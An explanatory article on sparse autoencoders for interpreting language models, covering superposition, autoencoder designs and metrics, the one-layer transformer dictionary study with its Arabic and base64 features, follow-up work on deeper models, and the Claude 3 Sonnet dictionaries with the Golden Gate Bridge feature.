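# Sparse feature extraction in small transformers and in production-scale language models

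## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into recognisable parts called features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a reader could point to in a text, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The features an autoencoder learns make up its dictionary. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs.

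*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The second dictionary held far more specific and abstract concepts than the first. Both the language model and the dictionary were larger in the second study, and much of the difficulty in comparing small models with large ones comes from separating the effects of the two.

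### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks, or sometimes parts of a character. The Arabic letter ث, for example, takes up two tokens in the one-layer model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, passes the vectors through its layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

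In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

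An attention head reads information from one token's residual stream and adds it to a later token's. For example, the vector for a pronoun can then include information about the noun it refers to.

The other main part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple function. In the one-layer model this is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another set of weights maps the results, called activations, back into the stream. The one-layer model has 512 neurons and a stream of 128 dimensions, a typical ratio of four to one.

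### Why single neurons mislead

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Because a neuron gives only one number per token, a high value doesn't show which of the four is in the text, and anyone who saw only the Korean examples would describe the neuron wrongly. A concept can also lack a neuron of its own. When the researchers looked for neurons with Arabic script among their twenty strongest examples, they found only one, and only one of its twenty examples was Arabic.

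There is even less reason to study single coordinates in the residual stream, because they are arbitrary. If you rotate the whole stream and adjust every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model has different coordinates but behaves identically.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model whose neurons each respond to one feature from the start. They forced activity to be so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a model with one neuron, either on or off, and text containing four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires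 for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to both.

### Directions and superposition

The alternative is to look for directions. The activations for a token are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, or per coordinate of the residual stream. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions across many of those dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, and the distance along a direction gives the strength of the concept. Some of the evidence is older than transformers. In word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

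Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network stores more such directions than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but if small departures from a right angle are tolerable, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. These departures cause interference, meaning that activity along one direction produces a weak signal along others. If each concept is rare, few are active on any one token, so they seldom interfere with each other, and a function such as the ReLU can remove the weak signals. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data, and cautioned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

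Interference also affects the weights between features, since crowded directions leave connections that serve no purpose and that the network would do better without. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, came to regard these connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general and not just on one example. Single directions also may not always be the right unit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies, some of which look for planes or curved surfaces instead.

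The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues used a working definition that they admitted was slightly circular, in which a feature is a property of the input that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. In work on dictionary learning, the word usually means, more concretely, one element of a trained dictionary. Experiments have to test whether those elements match the directions that the language model uses.

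An example with three directions in a plane shows why it is hard to recover the strengths of concepts from an activation vector. Suppose a network represents three concepts with the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. If it expresses only the first concept, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). But strengths of 3, 1 and 1 also give (2, 0), because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Even someone who knows the directions can't tell which strengths produced the vector, since there are two equations and three unknowns. The first answer is preferable only if we assume that few concepts are active at once. The same is true in thousands of dimensions, where the problem is known as compressed sensing. With sparsity, the answer is often recoverable, although finding the exact one is computationally hard.

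### The autoencoder

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance either. A sparse autoencoder learns directions and strengths together from a large sample of activation vectors. In the form that Templeton and colleagues use, an encoder first computes the strength of every feature for an activation vector x:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and the bias b_enc acts as a set of thresholds, so a feature is active when x lines up well enough with its row. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, which are the columns of a second matrix, W_dec:

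x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the sample:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty of this kind, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could copy its input without revealing any structure in it. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length one.

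Suppose the encoder rows and decoder columns are the three directions from the example, with no biases. For the vector (2, 0), the raw scores are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the two negative scores, which are interference, and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73), the scores are 1, 1 and −2, and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), half the original vector. If all three are present with strength 2, the vector is (0, 0), so every score is 0 and the decoder returns (0, 0).

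The penalty also causes training to settle on strengths that are too small, an effect known as shrinkage. In the earlier example of (2, 0), with λ set to 0.4, a strength of 2 gives no error and a penalty of 0.8. A strength of 1.8 gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a total of 0.76, the lowest possible.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI that reached as far as GPT-4, dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets all the others to zero:

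f(x) = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec))

The loss is then just ‖x − x̂‖². In the example, with k = 1, the vector (2, 0) gets its full strength of 2. The researcher also sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. But every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated its context, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. Other designs let the number vary from token to token. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features across many tokens, JumpReLU learns activation thresholds, and gated autoencoders compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against ranking these designs by reconstruction alone.

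A feature's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the one-layer experiment on another model, reported in a comment published with the original paper that the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. The encoder must distinguish a feature from its neighbours, so its row tilts away from theirs, while the decoder must reproduce the feature's contribution as it is. More powerful algorithms could distinguish features better than this encoder does. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because it can handle very large samples, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model could not use, since the model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder.

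### How researchers judge features

A sparse autoencoder can reach a low loss without learning meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having an entry for every possible direction, but those features would explain nothing.

Researchers usually start interpreting a feature by reading its top activating examples, the passages on which it is most active, and looking for what they share. These examples can make a feature seem more specific than it is. Many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to a single concept at their highest activations and reveal a mixture of concepts only at moderate ones, so Bricken and colleagues drew examples evenly from the whole activation range. They also distinguished specificity, whether the concept is present when the feature is active,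 from sensitivity, whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

Automated interpretability uses a language model to interpret features. In the one-layer study, Claude wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used it to predict the feature's strength on unseen tokens. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Templeton and colleagues added a simpler rating, in which Claude 3 Opus graded passages from 0, where the description is unrelated to the context, to 3, where it fits the activating text cleanly. Scores based on prediction can reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores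 well because it covers all the real activations, even though it also predicts many that never happen. They found that such failures become more severe as dictionaries grow and features narrow, so prediction scores are a questionable way to compare small and large dictionaries.

Steering tests a feature's effects by setting the feature to a chosen value while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Setting it to zero is called ablation. A careful edit changes only the feature's own contribution, replacing x with x + (new strength − old strength) dᵢ. This preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the effect of the edit is not mixed with the effect of losing that information. If the output changes as predicted, the feature has influence. This is weaker evidence about how the unedited model works because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, an edit can send a signal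 along a route that the model does not normally use.

Other measures apply to the dictionary as a whole. The number of features active per token, often written L0, measures how sparse the description is. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the average was below 300. Dead features are those that never activate on a large sample of text, so their number depends partly on the sample. The one-layer study used 100 million examples and the Claude 3 Sonnet study used 10 million tokens, so a very rare feature could count as dead in one study but not in the other.

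Explained variance is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always answering with the average activation vector. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. Loss recovered asks instead how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activations:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

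The baseline for this measure of recovered loss replaces the activations with zeros. The main dictionary of the one-layer study recovered 79%. Almost any reconstruction of the residual stream scores well, because zeroing the stream severely damages the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute. The two percentages are also on different scales, since zeroing the MLP of a one-layer transformer leaves its attention heads working.

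### Model size, dictionary size and training text

Model size is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the language model under study. Dictionary size is the number of features in the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for instance, uses 16,384 features as the standard size for each of three language models. The researcher also chooses how much text to use to train the dictionary, and this amount can differ from the amount used to train the language model. The one-layer transformer was trained on 100 billion tokens, while its dictionaries were trained on its activations from 8 billion tokens.

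Two smaller projects use models of very different sizes. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Pythia-70M, an open model with about 70 million parameters, and *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, uses Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion.

| Study | Language model | Dictionary size | Tokens used to train the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion |
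| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70M | 4,096 | 200,000 |
| *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | Qwen2.5-7B | 114,688 | 300,000 to 420,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion |

The Qwen dictionary is smaller than the largest one for the one-layer transformer, although Qwen is a far larger model. The one-layer study's main dictionary has 4,096 features, the same number as the Pythia dictionary, but was trained on 40,000 times as much text. The Qwen dictionaries reach an explained variance above 0.99, compared with at least 0.65 for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. However, the Qwen dictionaries were trained on 2,000 examples of a task in each language, and activations on such uniform text are probably much easier to reconstruct.

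A dictionary may have no feature for a concept because the language model never learned the concept, because the dictionary was too small to include it, or because it appeared too rarely in the training text. A larger language model would help only in the first case.

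## The one-layer experiment: what a dictionary finds in 512 neurons

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried to decompose what they considered the simplest language model that nobody really understood. Earlier work had explained a one-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP, because the mathematics of such a network can be rewritten without its hidden activations. This rewriting doesn't work for a network with an MLP. The team's model therefore has one attention block followed by one MLP of 512 neurons, and the dictionaries describe the activations of those neurons.

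*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of another team working on the same method, estimates that the model has about 13 million parameters. Nearly all of them are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. The attention heads and MLP together have only about 200,000, while the study's main dictionary has more than 4 million weights, about twenty times as many.

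The researchers trained the transformer on the Pile, a large public collection of text. To get training data for the dictionaries, they ran it on 40 million passages, kept the activations for 250 tokens from each, and used about four fifths of these activation vectors without repeating any. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. At four points during dictionary training, they reset dead features to match activation vectors that the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

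The largest dictionary has 256 features per neuron, but its size is a poor measure of how many concepts the team found. Most features in very wide dictionaries fired extremely rarely and had no obvious interpretation, according to a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series. This was a small problem in the main dictionary, where 168 of the 4,096 features were dead and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, leaving 3,636 for analysis.

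### Why one layer

Bricken and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing such a small model. It probably has fewer features than a large one, so a small dictionary might cover them all. Training it for a very long time takes little compute, and they hoped long training would produce cleaner representations. The effect of a feature on the model's output is also easy to calculate. Larger dictionaries kept finding more features, and rarer ones, so the hope of covering them all was not fulfilled.

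The calculation is easy because very little happens after the MLP. Its output goes into the residual stream, a normalization step rescales the stream, and a final matrix turns it into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. If a feature has direction d, each unit of its strength changes the logits by approximately

v = d W_down π L W_unembed

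Here W_down maps the neurons into the residual stream, π and L approximate the normalization by removing the mean and rescaling, and W_unembed produces the logits. The entries of v are the feature's logit weights. Doubling the feature's strength roughly doubles its effect on every logit. In a deeper model, later layers can combine a feature with others or respond to it only above some threshold, so no fixed list of weights fully describes the feature's effect.

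The one-layer model is an unusually favourable test because its output depends almost linearly on the MLP's activations, which makes it more likely to represent concepts as directions. The researchers warned that their results might therefore be less likely to generalize to models with many layers, although they took some reassurance from studies that had already found interpretable directions in deeper networks.

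### The Arabic script feature

Arabic is a convenient concept to test because its characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. This let the researchers build a detector that didn't depend on the dictionary. For a string of tokens s, it estimates

log (P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

which is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the Pile as a whole.

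One feature of the main dictionary fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens that activate it but only 0.13% of the training tokens. The share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its strength is above 5. Weak activations are therefore much less specific, but they also have less influence on the output.

The feature misses some Arabic script, which the dictionary divides among several features. In a random sample of passages, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "ال" ("al-", the Arabic definite article), and a different Arabic feature fired each time. When the tokenizer splits a letter into two tokens, the main feature typically fires only on the second, and yet another feature fires on the first. Even so, the main feature's correlation with the detector over 40 million tokens is 0.74, a figure that misses and false alarms both lower.

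None of this shows that the language model uses the feature. The dictionary is trained only on activations, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that has no bearing on the model's predictions. The logit weights suggest that the model does use this one. Most are close to zero, but a small separate group is strongly positive, mainly for Arabic characters and the tokens that begin a split Arabic letter. Logit weights can mislead, however, because the feature might be too weak in practice to matter, or might fire only where other features have already made Arabic tokens very unlikely.

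The researchers ablated the feature by setting it to zero throughout a passage. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, both where the feature had been strongly active and where it had been about half as active. It became better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as the full stop. The researchers also pinned the feature at the highest strength they had observed while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the model wrote Arabic script instead of more numbers.

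Lamsiyah and colleagues would class a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature has a role in the model's mechanism. For stronger evidence, they ask for further controls, including tests of alternative pathways. Ablation is more informative here than pinning because it removes activity that the model produced itself, whereas pinning activates the Arabic feature where it would normally be inactive. The path from the MLP to the output is also short, so there are fewer alternatives to rule out than in a deep model.

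No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. The feature's direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a very small part of its activity. Bricken and colleagues thought it made sense for languages to share a neuron, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once and they would seldom interfere. In Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, 92% of features were likewise spread over many neurons, and only 4% were concentrated mostly in one.

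The researchers ran similar tests on three other features, which respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols). They also looked for a counterpart to each feature in a second transformer.

| Feature | Correlation with the detector | Correlation with its twin in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
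| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figure for base64 probably reflects the detector more than the feature. The detector also reacts to hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, and the main dictionary divides base64 among three features. The DNA feature often did better than its detector, which missed sequences with spaces or punctuation. The researchers acknowledged that they had picked these examples because they were easy to check. The dictionary also contains a feature for text about fantasy games, for which there is no comparably simple detector.

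### What the other features respond to

Many features are context features, which respond to a kind of text, such as DNA or base64. The researchers found the number of token-in-context features even more striking. These respond to a particular token in a particular setting, such as "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

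There are two possible explanations for why the dictionary has a separate feature for "the" in physics, when one feature for "the" and another for physics would seem more economical. The first is that the autoencoder's L1 penalty favours the combined feature, because only one feature has to be active instead of two. The second is that the language model really does represent the combination. If it had only the two separate features, their effects on the logits would add up, so the model could favour words that follow "the" and words common in physics, but could not make a sharper prediction for the two together. Bricken and colleagues expected the second explanation to be at least partly right. If so, the number of such features may be partly due to the model having only one layer, since a deeper model could keep the two apart at first and combine them later.

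Other features resemble trigrams, three-token sequences in which the first two tokens predict the third. One predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Some features look like memorization of longer sequences. In a large dictionary, a series of features predicts part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from open-source software licences that the model must have seen many times.

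Some features concern places and people. When the grammar calls for a location, the features for Australia, Canada and Africa predict places in those regions. Features for individual people seemed very narrow, for instance responding to one person's name and predicting the words that follow. The researchers found nothing clearly comparable to the emotion neurons that earlier work had reported in a model trained on images and text.

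The features also reflect the choice of training text. One feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicts the full stop that comes next. It is active on 0.02% of tokens, which implies that abbreviations for PLOS journals make up at least one in 10,000 tokens of the Pile.

Every feature in the one-layer model can be read both as a detector of something in the text so far and as a predictor of what comes next. The base64 feature detects base64 and raises the probability of more base64. Reading a feature as a predictor can explain activations that look like mistakes. For example, the feature for "the" in mathematics also fires on adjectives such as "special". The feature predicts the rest of a noun phrase, such as "denominator", and nouns follow both "the" and those adjectives.

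Because a predicted token becomes part of the model's next input, features can activate each other in turn. When the model writes a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature fires on the capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another fires on the underscore and makes capitals more likely. The researchers compared such groups to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. No weights connect the two features, which work together only because each promotes the tokens that usually come next.

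### Ratings of features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues also tested randomly chosen features, because well-chosen examples can't show that the typical feature is interpretable. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. For each one, he saw the tokens it promoted and passages from across its range of activation. He proposed an interpretation, then gave points for his confidence in it, for how well the passages and promoted tokens fitted it, and for how specific it was. The maximum score was 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

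Jermyn scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, with 0 meaning that he could not form a hypothesis. Stronger activations fitted his interpretations better than weaker ones, possibly because some learned directions are at a slight angle to the ones the model uses.

The only rater was a member of the team that developed the method. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because features are much sparser than neurons. On randomly chosen text, an average of 88% of a feature's activations are zero, compared with 54% for a neuron, so a practised rater might often guess which was which. That alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 0 and 12.

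Automated tests covered far more features. Claude wrote descriptions of features and neurons, then used them to predict activations, and its predictions were significantly better for features. In a separate test, Claude used the same descriptions to decide whether each of 100 tokens could plausibly come next when a given feature was active. Half the tokens were random and half were among those the feature promoted most, excluding the top ten, so guessing would give 50%. Claude's average accuracy was 74% for features, 58% for neurons, and at chance for a transformer with shuffled weights.

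The logit test matters because the dictionary never had access to the model's output weights during training. If a description based on where a feature fires also predicts which tokens it promotes, that agreement must come from the language model. However, Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote each description, so part of the 74% may reflect an ability to extend a list of similar tokens. Claude had the same advantage when describing neurons, so that advantage doesn't explain why features did better.

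### A second model from another seed

If the same features appear in a separately trained model, they are less likely to be accidents of one training run. The researchers trained a second transformer with the same design, settings and text but a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights, and then trained a matching dictionary on it. They ran both models on the same 41 million tokens and looked for features that were active in the same places. They couldn't compare the directions in the two dictionaries, because neuron 12 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other.

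The Arabic feature's best match in the other model had a correlation of 0.91 and was, if anything, more specific to Arabic at low strengths. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The two models therefore looked much more similar when compared by features than by neurons. Where a feature had no good match, the models might have learned different things, or the dictionaries might have split the same concept into different features.

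The logit weights agree less well than the activity. For the two Arabic features, their correlation is only 0.23. Both features strongly promote Arabic tokens, but each also has small weights on thousands of unrelated tokens, and these differ between the models almost at random. Bricken and colleagues attributed these small weights to interference. The "pone" feature is an extreme case. Its activity has a correlation of 0.98 with that of its counterpart, but their logit weights are negatively correlated, although both promote the full stop. When the researchers counted only the weights for tokens that came next in the text, features with similar activity also had similar effects.

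Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's recurrence in both transformers does not by itself validate its supposed meaning. The two transformers also had identical designs and were trained on the same text, so a shared feature might depend on that design or that text. Bricken and colleagues called this kind of recurrence the most minimal form of universality one could hope for. They put more weight on the resemblance of some features, such as the base64 one, to neurons they had previously found in models of a different design.

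Later studies held the language model fixed and changed only the random seed used to train the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts two features as shared only if they are matched to each other by both their encoder rows and their decoder columns, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,072 features for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

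The median of 0.72 in the one-layer study measures how similar the features' activity is and has no cut-off, so these percentages do not contradict it. Nor do they show that larger language models have less reproducible features, because the dictionary for Llama was four times as large. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared a smaller fraction of their features, so dictionary size probably accounts for at least part of the difference. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, as in the one-layer study, agreed more than TopK dictionaries did.

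Features that fail to recur across training runs tend to matter less to the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

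Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings (fragments of words) in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones. Together, the unstable features still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each dictionary divided that region differently. A feature with no match in another dictionary may therefore reflect a concept that the other dictionary represents with a different set of directions, rather than one it lacks.

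The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. More data did not consistently improve automated interpretability scores. The 8 billion activation vectors in the one-layer study may have been more than it needed for good reconstruction, but not necessarily more than it needed to find reproducible features.

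### Small models with more layers

The one-layer results show that a dictionary can find interpretable features that no single neuron reveals, and that the language model uses at least some of them. They don't show how far this holds for a layer with others before and after it. For example, Bricken and colleagues noted that in their model a stronger activation must have a larger effect on the logits, apart from the rescaling in the normalization step. They had only heuristic arguments that this holds in larger models.

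In a parallel project, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had already tried the method on deeper networks. Their September 2023 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used dictionaries trained on the residual streams of Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24. Both teams built on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. Cunningham's team used far less data, between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, and made each feature's encoder row identical to its decoder column.

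Features were scored by automated interpretability, in which GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the feature's activations. Dictionary features scored higher on average than the residual stream's own coordinates and random directions. They also scored higher than directions found by principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently.

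The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, the dictionary was only about as good as independent component analysis, and in the final layer it brought hardly any improvement. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionaries were worse there or the scoring was at fault, since features in late layers are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. Individual features could also score low. The first five in one layer, which the team listed without selection, scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

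The features also affected the model's behaviour. Removing one that fired on apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words like "let's". A broader test used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers replaced the strengths of selected features with those from a version of the sentence with a different name in place of Bob. In Pythia-410M, changing a few dictionary features moved the predictions as far towards those for the other version as changing a larger number of principal components did.

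These dictionaries still lost a good deal of information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40. Cunningham and colleagues had mixed results on MLP activations, which the one-layer study had decomposed. Many features were more interpretable than neurons, but so many others were dead that some dictionaries had fewer live features than the MLP had neurons. Unlike Bricken and colleagues, the team did not reset dead features during training, which may explain some of the difference.

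The double role of features as detectors and predictors doesn't carry over unchanged to deep networks. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the share of features that line up with a coherent group of input tokens and the share that promote a coherent group of output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the input share was very high in the earliest layers and became negligible after about a third of the network, while the output share rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. In two Gemma 2 models, both shares were high at the beginning and end and lower in the middle. Those models use the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, so the pattern depends on a model's design as well as its depth.

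When Bricken and colleagues announced the one-layer results, they wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". They calculated that for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters. Many of its features would probably be so rare that training the dictionary might require a substantial fraction of the text used to train the language model, and could even cost more than training the model itself.

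## Production-scale experiments: Claude 3 Sonnet and its successors

In May 2024, about eight months after the one-layer results, Templeton and colleagues reported that the same method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The published features come from the version customers were using, which Anthropic had fine-tuned, meaning it had trained the model further to act as an assistant after training it to predict general text. The method also worked on the model before fine-tuning. Anthropic keeps the number of parameters confidential.

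### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain interesting abstract concepts. They also wanted to reduce a problem they call cross-layer superposition. Training does not force a model to compute a feature within a single layer, so several layers may each contribute part of it. A dictionary for one MLP would capture only that MLP's part. The residual stream adds up the contributions of all earlier layers, so a dictionary trained there can find the whole feature, as long as no later layer contributes to it. The researchers did not know how to handle features that later layers help to compute.

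| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many alive features. The researchers expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features. In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, which is under 0.03% of the features in even the smallest dictionary. The features explained at least 65% of the variance, so as much as 35% may remain unexplained.

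The compute needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so under a fixed compute budget, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. To find the best balance, the team trained many dictionaries and recorded the lowest loss for each budget. The loss fell approximately as a power law, with each doubling of compute reducing it by about the same proportion. As budgets grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

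These trends made training predictable, but they concern only the loss. The researchers had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, and they had no better measure. They acknowledged that it was unclear whether a lower loss reflected what they cared about.

The training text for the dictionaries resembled part of the general text used to train Claude. It contained no images and no conversations in Claude's assistant format. If a feature responds sensibly to either, the dictionary has generalized beyond its training data.

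### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the 34M dictionary is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The one-layer study could use simple detectors because Arabic text, for example, can be recognized by its letters, but no set of characters identifies text about a bridge. The team therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about 1,000 activations matched the description. Strong activations matched it very well, while weaker ones matched less well and included references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks.

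The Arabic feature in the one-layer model also became less specific at low strengths. Templeton and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the pattern in Claude. Strength might represent the model's confidence or how central an example is to the concept, interference from other features might cause false activations, or the description might be slightly wrong. Whatever the cause, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name describes only its strongest activations, so weak activity on a token is poor evidence that the text is about the bridge.

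To test whether the feature responds to mentions of the bridge in other languages, the researchers took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. On every sentence, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. Some of these sentences share no words with English text about the bridge, so the feature can't just be responding to the English name. But the test is small, and an encyclopedia's opening sentence refers to its subject about as explicitly as possible.

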